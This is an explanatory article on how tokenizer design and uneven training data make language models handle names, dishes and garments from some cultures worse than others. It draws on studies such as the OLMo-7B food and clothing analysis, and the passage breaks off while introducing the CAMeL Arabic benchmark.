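# How tokenizers and uneven training data make language models treat cultures differently

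## How frequency shapes a tokenizer and a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, and it can then continue a sentence, answer a question or translate. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single byte. A separate, fixed program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer can use only the tokens in its vocabulary, which is a finite list.

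Language models often handle the names, dishes, places and spellings of some cultures better than those of others. The two main suspected causes both depend on how often words occur. The training text mentions some cultures far more often, so the model has more examples of them to learn from. The tokenizer is also built from frequency counts, and it tends to keep common names whole and split rare ones into fragments. A name that is rare in the model's training text is usually rare in the tokenizer's too, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

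### What one occurrence of a word does

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts the next token in a stretch of text billions of times. Each time, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable in similar contexts.

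Suppose the phrase "for breakfast she had" occurs a hundred times in the training text, followed by "toast" 90 times and by "idli", a South Indian rice cake, 10 times, and that each word is one token. The total loss at those hundred positions is −90 log *p*(toast) − 10 log *p*(idli). It is lowest when the model gives toast a probability of 0.9 and idli 0.1, the same proportions as in the text. A real model generalizes over similar phrases instead of counting each one, but training still pushes its probabilities toward the proportions in the text. If the software then always picks the most probable next word, it completes the phrase with "toast" every time, even though "idli" followed it 10 per cent of the time in the text.

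In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns single facts. They resumed the training of OLMo, a model whose training text and intermediate versions are public, and inserted short passages about invented entities. The probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure and fell again as training continued on other text. The gains from repeated exposures added up. Models may do badly on rarely mentioned facts because the gain from one mention has time to fade before the next.

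Real facts follow a similar pattern. For *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained twelve small models on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had marked the mentions of each person, place or thing. This let them count how many passages contain both the subject of a question and its answer. Their models correctly answered 66% of the questions about pairs that often occur together, but only 7.4% of the whole test, which consists mostly of obscure facts. The joint count tracked accuracy better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page did. Larger models did better on frequent facts but hardly any better on rare ones. Frequency did not fully determine what the models learned, however. They forgot some very frequent facts during training and learned some rare ones, and they did better on frequent facts when the text used full names instead of pronouns or nicknames.

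Later training does not easily make up the difference. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tested models after a further round of pretraining and found that how often an entity had appeared in the earlier training data best predicted whether a model learned an updated fact about it. For several rare entities, no model ever learned the updated fact.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured the same pull at the scale of a whole corpus. They trained models from scratch on four collections of English text, with one tokenizer and one training recipe, and scored each collection against a set of tests by

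−Σ *Q*(*w*) log *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of word *w* in the test and *P*(*w*) its share in the training text. The score is low when the training text is rich in the words of the test. Lower scores went with higher accuracy on all ten tests. Since the collections also differ in genre and quality, Kim and colleagues went on to select documents within a single collection while holding the amount of training fixed. In one collection, accuracy on the targeted tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit by which the score fell, and four other tests showed no such trend. This is a data effect in the strict sense: the model-training data change, the tokenizer stays the same, and behaviour changes. The tests covered school science and common sense, so the size of the effect for dishes or surnames remains open.

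### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Developers fix a language model's vocabulary before pretraining starts. No list of whole words can be complete, and the neural-network translation systems of around 2015, whose lists typically stopped at 30,000 to 50,000 words, could not by themselves write a word outside the list. A vocabulary of single letters avoids that problem but makes every text very long. As a compromise, *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994. Part of the motive was to handle names, which made up 21 of the 100 rare German words that the paper examined.

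BPE starts from a sample of text, the tokenizer-training data. It counts how often each word occurs, splits the words into characters, and counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, weighting each word by its frequency. It merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair occurs, then repeats the counting and merging for as many rounds as the developer has chosen. The final vocabulary has one entry for each starting character and one for each merge.

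A corpus might contain four different words: "emily" ten times, "family" six times, "only" twice, and "emine", a Turkish woman's name, once. The pair l + y occurs 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 times, more than any other pair, so the tokenizer merges it first.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | emily | family | emine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | e m i l y | f a m i l y | e m i n e |
| 1 | l + y | 18 | e m i ly | f a m i ly | e m i n e |
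| 2 | m + i | 17 | e mi ly | f a mi ly | e mi n e |
| 3 | mi + ly | 16 | e mily | f a mily | e mi n e |
| 4 | e + mily | 10 | emily | f a mily | e mi n e |

After four merges, the vocabulary has 13 entries (nine letters and four merged symbols), including "emily". "Emine" still takes four tokens, and its one merged piece, "mi", comes almost entirely from the other two words. It would become a single token only at the eleventh merge, after every other word in the corpus. The difference comes from frequency, not spelling. If the two counts were swapped, so that "emine" occurred ten times and "emily" once, "emine" would be a single token after four merges and "emily" would still be in three pieces (emi, l, y).

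To split new text, the tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them. A name that never occurred in the sample is therefore still encoded, but in fragments. In English-to-German translation, Sennrich and colleagues used BPE to raise an accuracy score for rare words to 41.8, from 36.8 with a back-up dictionary.

Splitting a word into fragments changes the model's task. To write "emine" with the toy vocabulary, a model has to make four correct predictions in a row, using pieces that also belong to other words. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, give a French example. The tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT models cut *canard* (duck) into "can" and "ard", and *lapin* (rabbit) into "lap" and "in", so the first halves are the tokens of two unrelated English words. Across 41 languages, though, they found that words sharing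 a token are closer in meaning than expected by chance, so pieces often carry information about meaning. In languages outside the Latin alphabet, GPT-4's pieces carried little of this information, and those of its successor GPT-4o carried more. Whether a split does harm therefore has to be tested case by case.

Two other common algorithms are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece merges the pair that most improves the likelihood of the text under a simple language model, whereas BPE merges the most frequent pair. Unigram instead starts with far more candidate pieces than it needs and drops the least probable ones in rounds (*Between words and characters*, 2021). Kudo introduced Unigram in *Subword Regularization* (2018) and kept all individual characters in the final vocabulary, so that any word made of known characters can be encoded. All three algorithms depend on frequency statistics. According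 to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026), this lets frequent forms dominate, and the vocabulary captures rare words and low-resource languages poorly.

Tokenizers usually handle characters missing from their vocabulary by falling back to bytes. Computers store text as bytes, of which there are 256, and the standard encoding uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for most Chinese characters. A tokenizer with an entry for each byte can represent any text. Many current tokenizers run BPE on bytes from the start. With either method, a token may be only part of a letter. In Haslett and Cai's sample of 36,337 Arabic words, 63% begin with the same byte, so a token consisting of that byte alone gives hardly any clue to the word. GPT-4's tokenizer uses four tokens for the three-letter Arabic word for corn, while GPT-4o's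 uses two.

Even so, bytes can work better for a language that barely appears in a model's training data. *TokEval* (2026) compares tokenizers by bits per byte, which is the prediction loss on a text divided by its length in bytes. This measure accounts for differences in token length. When the tokenizer's training data was cut from 30 languages to six, the average over a large multilingual test set improved slightly, by 0.023 bits per byte. The proposed explanation is that a narrow vocabulary breaks unfamiliar languages into short, common fragments, for which the model's predictions are vague but well calibrated. A broader vocabulary produces longer, rarer tokens, which the model predicts as if they belonged to the languages it was trained on.

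### One vocabulary for many languages

GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, GPT-4's has 100,256 and GPT-4o's has 199,998. The model needs a separate set of numbers for each token, so the vocabulary cannot grow without limit, and each long English word in it leaves less room for words in languages such as Nepali. Multilingual BERT, a Google model that Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) studied in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, covers 104 languages with 119,547 tokens, or about 1,150 per language if they were split evenly.

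The usual measure of how well a tokenizer handles a language is fertility, the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. Its minimum is 1, when every word in the text has its own entry in the vocabulary. With the toy vocabulary above, the text "emily emily emine" has a fertility of (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. To compare languages, researchers also use the token premium, the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number the same text takes in English.

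Moving entries from one language to another measurably worsens tokenization of the first. *BHARATI* (2026) describes tokenizers for classical Indian languages that reserve more room for Indic scripts. English fertility is 1.69 with one of them, compared with 1.30 with GPT-2's tokenizer. On average, each entry moved from English to an Indic script lowered Indic fertility by about 0.001 and raised English fertility by about 0.0003. The tokenizers also treat word parts differently, so these changes can't be attributed to the number of entries alone, but English clearly lost less than the Indic languages gained. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023) found a similar imbalance. English-only tokenizers broke other languages into many more pieces, while multilingual ones were only slightly worse on English, for which about 33,000 entries may already be enough.

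Training a tokenizer on more text in a language does not always reduce the number of tokens needed to write that language, because most tokenizers first split text by a hand-written rule and never merge across the splits. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) examines rules that accept only letters as parts of a word. Nepali script writes many vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as marks, not letters, so such a rule cuts words at their vowel signs. With this kind of rule, increasing Nepali's share of the tokenizer's training data did not change fertility. The fix was to change the rule, as OpenAI had already done for one of its tokenizers.

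### Why token counts and performance go together

People have put far more text on the web in some languages, and about some cultures, than others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) looked at 30 languages besides English, and nine of them each made up less than 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers use such text to train both the tokenizer and the model. The tokenizer's training data determines which names stay whole, and the model's training data determines how much practice the model gets with each name. For the multilingual model *BLOOM* (2022), developers gave each language the same share of both datasets, so the same imbalance affected both. A rare name is then split into more pieces, and the model has fewer examples from which to learn how those pieces combine.

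A tokenizer and its language model can be trained on different text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's training data but almost absent from the model's, it becomes an under-trained token, a vocabulary entry about which the model has learned almost nothing.

The language itself is a third cause. A Turkish root can have millions of word forms, far too many for any vocabulary, so even a tokenizer trained on plenty of Turkish text splits Turkish words into pieces. Script also matters, because scripts differ in how many bytes they use per character. Words with several meanings cause a different problem. *Maqluba*, an Arabic rice dish, is also the ordinary word for "flipped". A frequency count of the string combines both meanings, so the word can be common enough to earn a token even when text about the dish is scarce.

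In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) examined how much of the performance gap between languages comes from their structure. They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string many word parts together, with fusional ones such as English. Across 1,989 small single-language models, prediction error was higher for agglutinative languages, even with equal numbers of training tokens. These languages also took 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but token count did not correlate with error across languages. In a second set of models, the developers had scaled each language's training text by the number of bytes it needs to express the same content, and the gap between the two types was no longer statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen conclude that the amount of data was the main cause. That is a fair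 reading, but the developers scaled the data for training both the tokenizers and the models, so the comparison does not separate the effect of one from the other.

A correlation between fertility (tokens per word) and accuracy does little to prove that fertility affects accuracy. If scarce training text raises fertility and also lowers accuracy, the two will be correlated even if fertility has no effect. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. Higher fertility was associated with lower accuracy in all 50 regressions. Twelve remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and in those, each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points in accuracy. Lundin and colleagues state that fertility is confounded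 with the amount of training data and that they do not separate the two.

Comparing models within one language removes differences in grammar and script, but the tokenizer's effect is still hard to separate from that of the training data. In Latin, *LAMB* (2026) found a correlation of −0.94 between the fertility of twelve tokenizers and average scores for part-of-speech tagging. The paper attributes this partly to overlap between the texts used to train the tokenizers and those used to train the models. The LAMB model, whose tokenizer was trained on a different corpus from the model, is an exception. It has the highest fertility of any Latin-specific model but still achieves top scores.

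Researchers can control for the amount of training data only if they can measure it. Yoo and colleagues studied an internal pattern in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, that separates its default assistant manner from role-play. The pattern was stronger and more like its English version in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, even after they controlled for fertility. But that share is a stand-in for the model-training data, which the developer has not published, and they suspect that it understates the Chinese part. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the languages with the least model-training data are the most sensitive to the tokenizer, but warns that scarce data and writing system go together in its sample. Fertility also has no fixed meaning across languages. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that it cannot distinguish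 splits that the language requires from splits caused by a poor allocation of vocabulary entries.

Rust and colleagues trained new models for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish on Wikipedia text, once with a tokenizer made for the language and once with the shared tokenizer of multilingual BERT. They also fitted both tokenizers to multilingual BERT. The training text was the same within each pair, so any difference comes from the tokenizer. Models with the dedicated tokenizer scored higher in 38 of 48 comparisons, by as much as 6.1 points in Indonesian question answering. More training text also helped. Older models with the same kind of tokenizer and more text scored higher than the new ones in 18 of 24 settings. The new models were small by present standards, but the results establish that both the tokenizer and the data affect performance. A two-by-two experiment, which trains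 a model with each combination of two tokenizers and two corpora, can also show whether one effect depends on the other.

### Language and culture

Most of this evidence compares languages, but text in one language can come from or describe many cultures. People write English in Lagos, Mumbai and Chicago, and Arabic newspapers report on Paris as well as Cairo. A language's fertility is an average over all of this text. A tokenizer can have low fertility on English prose and still cut a Yoruba surname into four pieces, because such surnames are a tiny part of the text.

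A test of cultures can therefore use a single language and compare cultural entities, meaning names, places, dishes, garments and similar items associated with a particular culture. The tokenizer and grammar are the same for all of them, but the entities differ in how often they appear in the training text, how many tokens they take, and often how well the language's spelling suits a foreign name. Another design keeps the culture fixed and changes the language, for instance by asking about the same Korean dish in Korean and in English. If the model answers correctly in only one language, the facts about the dish cannot be the reason, since they are the same in both. But changing the language changes both the tokens and the training text the model draws on, so this design does not separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the data either.

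Both designs test for culturally asymmetric behaviour, a systematic difference in a model's accuracy, probabilities or default choices between comparable items from different cultures. The result depends heavily on how researchers decide which items are comparable. If they pair an Egyptian city with an American one of the same population, the difference in web coverage still affects the result. Pairing cities that the training text mentions equally often removes most of that difference, but it leaves few well-known cities to choose from in the culture with less coverage. It also requires access to the training text, which most developers do not provide.

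## Food and clothing for 110 cultures in OLMo-7B

OLMo-7B is the version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its training text is Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens that anyone can search. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses Dolma to trace what the model writes about a culture back to the documents that mention that culture. If uneven training data makes models treat cultures differently, the link should be easiest to see in a model whose training text is public.

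The researchers had the model complete "My neighbor is [culture]. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" for food and "My neighbor is [culture]. He is probably wearing" for clothing. Other versions replaced "he" with "she" or "my neighbor". For each of 110 cultures, they generated 100 completions of each version, or 300 per topic. The software picked each token at random from at most the 50 most probable tokens, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and stopped at the first full stop or after 30 tokens. A second model then listed the items in the completions, which included 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments.

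### Tracing a dish to its documents

When the model completes the Indian prompt with "naan", it may have learned the link from text about Indian food, or it may have produced the word for some other reason. Li and colleagues built a method called MEMOED (from "memorization from pretraining document") to distinguish these cases. MEMOED finds the documents that link an item to a culture, then checks whether the link is much stronger for that culture than for others.

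For each document that mentions both the item and the culture, the method computes three numbers. The token distance is the smallest number of tokens between a mention of the culture (its country or nationality) and a mention of the item. The sentence distance is the same thing in sentences. The signal-to-noise ratio compares mentions of the culture with mentions of all other cultures in the document:

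*d*_SNR = log₂ [ mentions of this culture / (mentions of all other cultures + ε) ],

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is about 0 when the two counts are equal, 1 when the culture has twice as many mentions as all the others together, and −1 when it has half as many.

When the ratio is 0 or more, a document counts as evidence if the item and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch of text that OLMo-7B processes at once. When the ratio is between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences of each other. The second rule makes it possible to count a passage on Indian food from a page that is mostly about other countries.

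Li and colleagues show two documents that meet the criteria for the pair naan and India. One has a ratio of 6.599, so the fraction inside the logarithm is about 97, and only four tokens separate the two words. The other has a ratio of −0.982, so it mentions India about half as often as all other cultures combined, but naan and India occur in the same sentence.

The method then computes a contribution score for each culture, which is the number of documents that pass for that culture divided by the number of documents that contain the item. Suppose 10,000 documents mention naan and the model produced it for ten cultures. If 4,000 documents pass for India, 500 for Pakistan and 100 for each of the other eight, the scores are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.01. The method converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average of the ten. India's is 3.0 and Pakistan's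 is just below zero. The threshold is 2.6, so naan counts as memorized for India only. The naan counts are invented. The real z-score of biryani, a spiced rice dish that also counts as memorized for India, is 3.86. For roast turkey, no culture reaches 2.6.

If the model produced an item for five cultures or fewer, z-scores are unreliable, so the item goes to the culture with the highest contribution score, as long as that score is above 1/110. An item that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never count as memorized, however closely the documents tie it to one of them, because its z-scores are too low to pass the threshold. The largest possible z-score among *n* values is √(*n* − 1), which is 2.24 for six values and 2.45 for seven.

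Li and colleagues checked the labels by asking 257 people born in eight of the cultures whether each item belonged to their own culture. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.845 for clothing and 0.670 for food. Some of the disagreement reflects well on the method. For example, it labelled the business suit as memorized for Japan, which fairly reflects what people write about Japanese clothing, even though people wouldn't call a suit Japanese.

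The label "memorized" is still a claim about the corpus, because the method doesn't examine the model's internals or test whether removing documents changes the output.

### What the model wrote

Li and colleagues sort the completions into four kinds. An item is a *memorized association* if it passes the test for the culture in the prompt. It is a *diffuse association* if the model produced it for at least half of the 110 cultures, as it did with generic items such as rice and jeans. It is a *cross-culture generalization* if it counts as memorized for one culture but the model produced it for another. *Weak-association generalization* covers vaguer items that the model may have derived from other items, such as "robe" from "kimono" or "black t-shirt" from "t-shirt".

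| Kind | Example | Share of unique items (food / clothing) | Share of responses (food / clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | miso soup for Japan | 46% / 26% | 4.12% / 0.76% |
| Diffuse | rice, jeans | 4% / 11% | 79.2% / 91.12% |
| Cross-culture | kimono for South Korea | (already among the memorized) | 11% / 4% |
| Weak-association | "long top" for India | 38% / 65% | 5% / 3.1% |

The two pairs of percentages answer different questions. In a list of every food the model ever named, with each food entered once, nearly half the entries count as memorized for some culture. In the text a user would actually see, memorized food makes up about one response in 25 and memorized clothing fewer than one in 100. "Rice" is a single entry in the list but turns up in a great many responses. (The clothing counts add up to slightly more than the number of garments, so the shares of unique garments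 are approximate.)

Cultures with more documents tend to have more memorized items. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, is 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Of the 110 cultures, 97 have at least one memorized food, with an average of about 11. Only 45 have a memorized garment, with an average of about two. The correlations barely changed when Li and colleagues lowered the threshold from 2.6 to 2. They were also positive in a later version of OLMo-7B, but that check used only ten cultures, chosen from near the top and bottom of a ranking by variety of output. Choosing from the extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

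Document counts leave a good deal unexplained. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for a little under half of the variation in rank, and the individual figures that Li and colleagues presented with the paper show why:

| Culture | Documents in Dolma (millions) | Memorized foods |
|---|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2.6 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 31.4 | 0 |
| Mexico | 60.3 | 57 |
| China | 173.2 | 58 |

New Zealand has twelve times as many documents as Trinidad and Tobago, but neither has any memorized food. China has almost three times as many documents as Mexico but only one more memorized dish. One likely reason is that the test favors distinctive foods. A culture that shares most of its cooking with Britain and Australia will seldom stand out from them by 2.6 standard deviations, however much people write about it.

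The method may also produce some of the correlation by itself. A culture that appears in more documents has more chances to appear near any given dish, including unrelated ones, which raises its contribution score. The signal-to-noise rule limits this problem but does not remove it.

### How generic items crowd out specific ones

Ninety-eight foods, 4% of the list, account for 79.2% of the food responses. Li and colleagues attribute this to sheer frequency. For each generic item they compute an overshadowing ratio, the average of its count in Dolma divided by the count of each memorized item:

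*r* = (1/*N*) Σ count(generic item) / count(memorized item *j*),

where the sum runs over all *N* memorized items. Almost every generic garment occurs at least 1,000 times as often as the memorized ones.

In text about people from everywhere, "jeans" or "a shirt" follows "he is probably wearing", and most of that text doesn't mention a nationality. The model still applies what it learned from this text when the prompt includes the word "Yemeni". The few documents about Yemeni dress have to make a particular garment more probable than a shirt, and for most cultures the equivalent documents fall far short of doing so. The model produced no memorized garment for Yemen or Myanmar.

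Generic items with a higher ratio *r* also appeared for more cultures, with correlations of 0.519 for food and 0.551 for clothing. The memorized items in the formula are the same for every generic item, so ranking generic items by *r* is the same as ranking them by their own frequency. The correlations therefore show that more common generic items appear for more cultures. They don't directly measure how often a generic item replaced a specific one, so they support the explanation less than they seem to. When Li and colleagues counted documents instead of occurrences, the correlation for food was only 0.358.

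The model can give mostly generic responses even for cultures that appear often in its training data. The United States is among the most frequent cultures in Dolma, yet about 96% of the model's responses for American clothing are generic items and 3% are memorized ones. Jeans and t-shirts may well be correct for an American neighbour, but they are generic because people in other cultures wear them too. By contrast, memorized items make up 42.2% of responses for Mexican food, almost 30% for Indian food and 11.5% for Chinese food.

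Other research has found crowding out in factual questions. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate at which a model replaces a less popular fact with a more popular one rises with the logarithm of their relative popularity *P*:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*_c),

where α and *P*_c are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the imbalance then adds the same amount to the error rate. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), between 40% and 70% of models' wrong answers name something more popular than the right answer. That is weaker evidence, because about half would do so if popularity played no part and wrong answers were on average as popular as right ones.

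### Kimonos for Korean neighbours

When the model names a specific food or garment for a culture, the item often belongs to a better-documented culture. The more food documents a culture has, the more often its memorized dishes appear in the model's output for other cultures (a correlation of 0.716, and 0.763 for clothing). Cultures with fewer food documents also receive more dishes from elsewhere (−0.521), but clothing shows almost no such pattern (−0.099).

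The kimono is classified as memorized for Japan, and the model produced it next most often for South Korea. Li and colleagues suspected that documents mentioning both cultures lead the model to associate the garment with both. They extracted the main topics from documents containing Japan, South Korea and "kimono", and found fashion, Asian art, traditional clothing and weddings among them. A page comparing East Asian wedding dress, for example, could place "Korean" close to "kimono" without stating that Koreans wear one. The model also produced kimonos for El Salvador, but the topics of the corresponding documents included martial arts, "dell" and "laptop", so shared subject matter can't explain every case.

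Some of these transfers are not errors. The model produced biryani most often for India and second most often for Pakistan, where it is a staple, but Li and colleagues class the Pakistani responses as cross-culture generalization because India has the higher score. They also assign the hijab to Iran, so it counts as a transfer when the model gives it to a Saudi neighbour. For Trinidad and Tobago, where 19% of the food responses are transfers, the examples are chicken tikka masala from India, channa (chickpeas) from Pakistan, boiled yam from Nigeria and chow mein from China. Trinidadian cooking has Indian, African and Chinese roots, and channa is the filling of the country's best-known street food. The method assigns a shared dish to the culture with the most text about it, so it overstates how often the model is wrong about the others.

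### How models learn rare facts

The idea that a model needs many documents to learn a fact is older than this work. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

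Kandpal and colleagues then tested the cause directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions from its training data, and training it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those that had had few, most of which the model had already got wrong. They also found that five large text collections agree closely on which facts are rare, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another web corpus therefore mostly adds more text about things already well covered. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (2026) reports that a few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often in the training text of a newer model, OLMo-2-13B, while most of the 215 countries and territories appear far less.

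Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into OLMo's training and found that the resulting gains faded between exposures. They concluded that if the gap between two mentions is long enough for the whole gain to disappear, the model never learns the fact, no matter how long training lasts. They call this gap the learnability threshold. Li and colleagues use it to explain why rarely mentioned cultures have so few memorized items. The explanation fits well, since both groups studied OLMo-7B and Dolma. But Chang and colleagues estimated the threshold by extrapolating from invented facts, and nobody has measured how far apart the mentions of a Trinidadian dish are in Dolma.

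Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) changes part of this picture by testing separately whether models have stored a fact and whether they can recall it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply the answer when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it, asked from both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be stored, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that a model could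 not recall directly.

The neighbour prompt tests recall without giving the model a passage that might help, so OLMo-7B may know of a dish that never appears in 300 completions. Missing knowledge is still a more likely explanation for OLMo-7B than for GPT-5, because small models store less. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted tasks at controlled frequencies into the training of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the rare tasks. Another reason is that the facts Calderon and colleagues tested all appear on Wikipedia, while many local dishes do not.

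Increasing model size alone has not solved the problem for food, at least in mid-sized models. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes an English-language test of downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters on nine cultural domains. None got the food category right, and the larger ones did no better. The test did not include the large closed models.

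### Post-Soviet dishes in Russian and Ukrainian

In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked more directly which country a dish comes from. They collected 1,147 dishes in Russian and 823 in Ukrainian, partly from a public database and partly from web text. They then tested two models of about 70 billion parameters, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, on 433 post-Soviet dishes with names in both languages. Since many dishes come from several countries, they scored each answer by dividing the number of countries in both the answer and the correct list by the number in either. Chak-chak, a honey cake, comes from Russia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, so answering "Russia" alone scores 0.2.

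The models did poorly on dishes from the Caucasus and Central Asia, and they named Russia and Ukraine too often. For dishes common to both countries, they tended to name Russia when asked in Russian and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

Lavrouk and colleagues then counted how often each dish shares a document with each country in mC4, a multilingual web corpus. Scores rose with the number of documents that pair a dish with a correct country, and rose more steeply with those documents' share of all documents that pair the dish with any country. A dish can therefore be common on the web and still have an unclear origin if much of the text pairs it with the wrong countries. The contribution score in MEMOED depends on a similar share, so the two studies support each other on this point, though they used different models, languages and tasks.

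In a sample of 400 wrong pairings per language, many of the Russian and Ukrainian ones came from faulty web scraping, which can combine unrelated text in one document. English had no comparable problem. So part of a less-documented culture's disadvantage comes from the quality of its text rather than the amount.

Spelling also divides the evidence about a dish. Many Ukrainians mix Russian words into Ukrainian, a mixture known as surzhyk, and 41% of the mentions of these dishes in the Ukrainian part of mC4 use the Russian name. The models did worst on the origin question in Ukrainian when the two names were about equally common. The names differ by only 2.3 characters on average, but a tokenizer treats them as different strings and may split them differently, and each name has only part of the dish's total count. Lavrouk and colleagues did not examine the tokens, and they had to use mC4, which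 dates from 2019, as a stand-in for the models' own training data.

### What a single tokenizer leaves open

Li and colleagues used one model with one tokenizer, which applied the same merges to text about every culture. The tokenizer could still contribute to the differences between cultures, because it usually keeps a common word like "rice" whole and splits the name of a rare dish. A correlation with document counts therefore also reflects any effect of the number of tokens.

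Splitting a name into tokens does not in itself make it less probable. The probability of a two-token dish name is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first. A model that had perfectly learned the proportions in its training text would give the name the same total probability whether or not it was split. Real models learn imperfectly, which can put split names at a disadvantage, especially when their tokens also appear in other words.

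The sampling rules are another possible source, and they can help or hurt dishes with multi-token names. The software considers only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so a single-token dish that ranks 60th cannot appear. If the same dish takes two tokens and its first token also begins several common words, that token may make the top 50, and the dish can still appear. But each extra token is another point at which the dish can drop out, and a five-token name uses a sixth of the 30-token limit. Li and colleagues got more than 90% of the same items with cut-offs of 20 and 80 tokens, so the top-50 rule probably matters little. They did not report a test of the 30-token limit.

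Evidence from other models is mixed on whether being a single token gives a word an advantage. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) tested how well two models of medical text with different vocabularies predict a hidden word. They did about equally well except on the two most frequent groups of words. The paper attributes this difference to one vocabulary having single tokens for many very common words, which biases that model towards predicting them. If OLMo-7B has a similar bias, its tokenizer would add to the advantage of rice and shirts. But *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models tested on Arabic text did worst on Arab place names that are a single token.

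The insertion experiment by Chang and colleagues avoids this problem. They showed the model some invented passages once and others ten times, using the same tokenizer throughout, so the difference between one exposure and ten comes from the data. The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues also removed documents relevant to a question without changing the question's wording. The two experiments make it very likely that document counts matter for dishes too, but neither tested dishes or shows how much of the gap between Mexico and Trinidad the counts explain.

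Dolma and the OLMo tokenizer are both public, so a partial check would be easy. Researchers could group dishes by how many documents mention them, then see whether dishes whose names take more tokens appear less often in the model's output than others in the same group. A stronger test would be to add documents about Trinidadian food and retrain the model with the same tokenizer.

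## Arab and Western entities in Arabic text

OLMo-7B tended to name more of a culture's dishes when its training text had more documents about that culture. But in Arabic, some of the most frequent Arab names are among those that language models recognize least well. Tarek Naous and Wei Xu investigated why in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, and their explanation links models' different treatment of cultures to the tokenizer more directly than most other research does.

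They point out that many Arab places, dishes and people share their names with ordinary Arabic words, such as *maqluba*, a rice dish whose name means "flipped". Tokenizers usually keep such common words whole, so the model starts from the same internal representation for both meanings. Western names in Arabic spelling rarely have a second meaning, so this problem seldom affects them.

### The CAMeL benchmark

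*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that models treat Arab and Western entities differently in Arabic text. Its benchmark, CAMeL, has 20,368 entities and 628 sentences adapted from posts on Twitter (now X), each with a blank for an entity. The entities are personal names, dishes, drinks, garments, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. In 250 of the sentences, only an Arab entity suits the blank. In one, for example, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and then names what they made that day. In the other 378 sentences, either an Arab or a Western entity suits the blank.

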